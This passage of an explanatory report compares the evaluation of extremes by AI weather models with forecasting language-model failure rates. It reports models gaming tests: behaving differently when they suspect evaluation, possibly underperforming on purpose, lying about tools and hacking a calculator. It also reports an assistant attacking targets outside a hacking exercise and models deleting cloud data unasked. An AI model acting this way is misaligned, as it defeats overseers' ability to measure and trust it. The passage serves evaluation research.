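The last two versions of the data each left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Models trained on them could still forecast some Category 5 storms in the missing basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, because their winds and pressure are related differently from those of tropical cyclones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a natural example, the 2024 rain in Dubai, which was unprecedented there.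 Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast forecast it well, possibly because similar extremes had happened in other regions.

Sun and colleagues showed that FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, could not extrapolate to storms much stronger than those in its training data. They only speculate that other models have the same limit.

### Forecasting many possible outcomes

A model that produces a range of possible forecasts, called an *ensemble*, doesn't have to blend them into one. Some developers train such models on the CRPS, which rewards an accurate spread of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The researchers set the thresholds for extremes from past weather and scored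 every case in 2022, including those without extremes, so their main results avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Standard statistical corrections improved ECMWF's score by 14%. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble predicted, while both AI ensembles predicted frequencies within about 6% of the true one.

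Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. This measure includes only cases where a record occurred. The corrected ECMWF ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure, but it forecast records too often.

The choice of reference data mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast as their reference. It contained 795,818 cases of record heat, while ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and at some hours ECMWF's ensemble predicted records better. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three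 and a half. The station readings make the result fairly convincing for heat, but it covers only one year.

In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) tried to capture rare events by making the ensemble very large. They trained 29 networks separately on the squared error and started each from slightly different conditions. The full ensemble had 7,424 members, but they tested extremes on a small version, using measures that included the threshold-weighted CRPS, and judged its extreme forecasts reliable. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance, a perfect 50-member ensemble has a 95% chance of missing it entirely, while a perfect 7,424-member ensemble has about a 0.06% chance. Adding members helps only if at least one of the networks can produce the event.

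### Tropical cyclones

AI models forecast a cyclone's track better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But its forecast peak winds were too weak for the first several days, while ECMWF's stayed within 10% of the reference.

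Every storm in the test had reached hurricane strength, so even unbiased forecasts would tend to look too weak. This can't by itself explain why the AI models underestimated the strength of the same storms by more than ECMWF did. Chalumeau and colleagues also point out that judging forecasts of whether a cyclone will form would require cases in which none did.

Training AI weather models specifically on cyclones helps them forecast cyclones. *TCBench*, a January 2026 benchmark, found that most global models, including physics-based ones, had little or no ability to forecast rapid intensification. The exceptions were a model trained for extreme events and AI forecasts with statistical corrections. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on global weather together with records of nearly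 5,000 observed cyclones. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also forecast wind speed better than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model, with significant gains up to about three days ahead.

WeatherNext Cyclones raised the critical success index for rapid intensification (a wind speed increase of at least 30 knots in 24 hours) from just under 0.3 to 0.5. The index penalises false alarms. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. At longer ranges, the centre's average of several models predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so physics-based models are still useful.

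By late 2026, the best AI ensembles were better than the leading physics-based ones at forecasting record heat and cyclone tracks, and specially trained models had largely closed the gap on cyclone strength. How well AI ensembles perform beyond the range of their training data is less clear. Zhang and colleagues expect them to have the same difficulty as single forecasts, because both learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues accept that such limits may exist but found that they did not make AI forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

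### Choosing the test cases

Results from individual disasters conflict. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave that summer. Larger benchmarks reduce this problem. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) selected 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and cyclones by fixed rules, without looking at the forecasts, so nobody could pick events that suit a favoured model. But the rules select only events that happened, so the benchmark leaves out false alarms, such as a heatwave predicted for a week that turned out to be ordinary.

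*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from disaster databases, news reports and research papers. It also includes marginal events for heatwaves, freezes and severe storms, so that models can lose points for exaggerated forecasts.

### What carries over to language models

A problem similar to the forecaster's dilemma arises in safety tests that contain only dangerous requests, because a chat assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones would be the equivalent of marginal events.

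Developers could also adapt the experiment by Sun and colleagues to test monitoring models. They could remove the most severe known incidents from a monitor's training data, retrain the monitor and check whether it still recognises those incidents. A good average score on milder incidents would not show that the monitor can recognise severe ones, since FourCastNet's average error hardly changed when it lost the ability to forecast the strongest storms.

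The smoothing mechanism in AI weather models does not carry over directly to language models. A language model normally samples one answer instead of averaging all the possible ones, so a rare harmful answer can appear at full severity. Assistants also face attackers who search for prompts that the model handles badly, and weather forecasting has no such adversary.

The largest difference between evaluating weather models and chat assistants is in measurement. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, but the developer of a chat assistant can't measure most harms on a physical scale and may never learn what a user did with an answer. Even with thermometer readings, two standard datasets disagreed about most of the heat records of 2022, and Wessel and colleagues also checked weather station data. When two graders disagree about which of an assistant's answers are severe,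 an evaluator can ask people to review them, but the reviewers still have only the text to judge and can't measure the harm it caused.

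## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

OpenAI now predicts how often a new model will misbehave in public use, then counts the cases after release to check the prediction. Williams and colleagues call the prediction method *deployment simulation*.

### Replaying real conversations

The method reuses conversations that people had with the previous model. It has five steps:

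1. Draw recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and take the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

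Because the openings occur in the same proportions as in public use, the share of flagged replies directly estimates how often such replies would occur there. But the simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users would have reacted to the new model.

The roughly 1.3 million conversations took place with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A GPT-5 grader checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

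The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got seven right (54%). Three of those tests' six errors concerned extremist content. No model had given a bad answer to the difficult prompts on extremism, so the tests predicted no change each time. The difference is much less decisive without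 extremism, since the simulation was right for nine of the other ten rates and the difficult prompts for seven.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over the three releases, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, repeating the previous model's rates would have been about as accurate as the simulation. The correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the repeated rates, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

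Williams and colleagues preregistered this comparison as their main test, and the simulation failed it (p = 0.66). It scored better than a forecast of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. They point out that the simulation came closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because their rates changed.

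The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4. All figures are per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means the simulation had the larger penalty.

| Behaviour | Actual rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
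| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | −0.4 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Sum over all 20 behaviours | | | | +64.6 |

A few common behaviours determine the result. Excluding fabricated facts, the sum would be about −35 and the simulation would have won. The team had also mistakenly registered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting that one number raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

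The 21-fold error on calculator hacking was the largest, and the five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own public conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to sample replies, which OpenAI has since changed.

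### What the scores reward

The preregistered comparison used the log score, which is proper. Suppose a rare behaviour has an actual rate of r and a forecaster states k times that rate. The expected penalty per reply, beyond that of a perfect forecast, is about

r × (k − 1 − ln k)

The penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the true rate, r, so an error about fabricated facts counts 70 times as much as an equally large error about extremism, regardless of how much harm each behaviour does. The score also penalises overestimates more than underestimates, although a safety team would usually prefer an overestimate. The penalty is 0.31r for forecasting twice the true rate and 0.19r for forecasting half of it. For a 21-fold error, it is about 17r for an overestimate and 2.1r for an underestimate.

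A developer could multiply each behaviour's penalty by a severity weight fixed in advance, and the score would still be proper. Williams and colleagues did not apply such weights.

The multiplicative error treats overestimates and underestimates alike and is easy to read, but it is unreliable for very small counts, so it is used only as a description. Adding half a case to each count avoids dividing by zero, but it means that finding no cases in 200,000 simulated replies and none in 700,000 real ones would register as a 3.5-fold error.

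Neither score helps with failures too rare to appear. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. They assume that their search for new kinds of misbehaviour is sure to detect a kind only if it appears at least ten times, so for GPT-5.4 they could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling, but warn that old conversations may never test a new model's new abilities.

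### When the model suspects a test

A failure rate measured in tests predicts the rate in public use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about how someone might be overseeing it, and found them in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of records from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

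Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it identifies a case as a likely test. If this happens in a random 10% of test cases, the measured failure rate is only 10% too low, but if it happens in 99% of them, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one. Even 10% could hide most failures if those are the cases where the model would otherwise be most likely to misbehave.

A model may still suspect that it is being tested when the test replays real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so some of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the replay. After OpenAI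 excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than its predecessor. But this check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, and Astra controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of its own samples from Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch Astra deliberately underperforming.

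The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it correctly recognizes that the environment is simulated, 12% overestimates how often it would do so in real use.

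### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts, but it has not checked all of them against results. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment rules, and called the method experimental. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted 8.6 in 100,000. By then it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates.

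It instead reported how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behaviour in GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulation's realism but doesn't test a forecast, because it leaves out any change in what users ask. In a rougher but more encouraging check, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work, and monitoring of use by OpenAI staff then showed an increase of similar size.

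These coding simulations record severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies when the action is part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on the model's intentions, not on the damage. On the same tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Neither received a level 4 flag, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such flags.

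The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. A false-positive rate of only 0.06% would produce all of Astra's flags. OpenAI tested an earlier version of the monitor on 21 transcripts that people had labelled as level 3, and it caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%.

Outsiders can make rough forecasts from public data. In a companion post, OpenAI replaced its private conversations with ones from the public WildChat collection. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, only a little better than chance.

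### A worked report card

The following report card is for an invented assistant that handles refunds and account changes for an online shop. It has a million conversations a week, and most of its mistakes have a cost in dollars.

| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scale | Cost of a mistake in dollars, with $1,000 or more counting as severe | Graded levels are common, but dollars are a proposal |
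| Input distribution | 200,000 openings drawn at random from last month's conversations | OpenAI's practice |
| Observed rate | 12 severe mistakes, or 6 per 100,000 (95% interval 3.1 to 10.5) | Established statistics |
| Rare-event estimate | Handing an account to an impostor: none seen, estimated at 2 in 10 million | Tried on small open models, but a proposal for release reports |
| Extrapolated level | One conversation in a million costs more than $3,300 (range $2,000 to $5,900) | Established for floods, but unproven for language models |
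| Forecast for the first week | 6 severe mistakes per 100,000, with a distribution for the costliest one | OpenAI publishes rates, but the distribution is a proposal |
| Later score | Log score against "no change", and threshold-weighted CRPS for the costliest mistake | Williams and colleagues used the first, but the second is a proposal |

The rare-event estimate comes from importance sampling on 1,000 of the openings, so it can miss failures that only rare requests cause. The company calculated the extrapolated level, a return level, from the 400 mistakes that cost more than $100. The fit has σ = 180 and ξ = 0.2, with a standard error of 0.06 for ξ. The range in the table comes from varying ξ by two standard errors with σ fixed. As checks on the fit, the company reports that ξ stays between 0.15 and 0.25 at neighbouring thresholds, and that the curve predicts 12.5 mistakes of $1,000 or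 more, close to the 12 observed.

In the first week, the company counts 70 severe mistakes in a million conversations, or 7 per 100,000. The previous model's rate was 9 per 100,000. The forecast's total log score is 1.6 better than that of a "no change" prediction, so the result was about five times as probable under the forecast as under "no change".

However, the most expensive mistake cost $9,000, and the fitted curve gave only a 1.3% chance of one that large in a week. With a threshold of $5,000, the threshold-weighted CRPS for that week is about $3,600, compared with about $20 in any week without a mistake above $5,000. The curve could still be right after one bad week, but the company should find out whether a new kind of fault caused the loss.

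A developer can manipulate every line of the report card to get a better result. It could raise the severity threshold after seeing the results, or record a $3,000 loss as four mistakes of $750. To prevent this kind of splitting, the card should count all losses from one conversation as a single loss.

The input distribution looks safer if the developer drops awkward conversations. Some exclusions are justified, for example by privacy, but the card should state how much of the traffic the developer removed. Replacing real customers with simulated ones also changes the distribution. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, 89% of real conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

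A grader that misses half the severe mistakes halves the observed failure rate. Outside reviewers can detect this by planting known failures among the outputs it grades. A developer could also get a rare-event estimate near zero by sampling from an altered model that almost never makes the relevant mistake, so reviewers should ask for estimates from several models altered in different ways. They should also ask for the extrapolated level at every threshold, because a developer can otherwise try ten thresholds and report only the lowest result.

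A developer can also game the forecast by predicting too high a rate and then presenting the real one as good news. A proper scoring rule penalises this, but only if someone calculates the score. The developer can prevent that by changing the grader or the simulation after each release, so that old forecasts can't be compared with new measurements. OpenAI's change to its simulation had this effect on the GPT-5.5 forecasts, though nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change for this reason. A developer can keep the comparison possible by keeping the old software and running it on a sample of the new model's conversations until the forecast has been scored.
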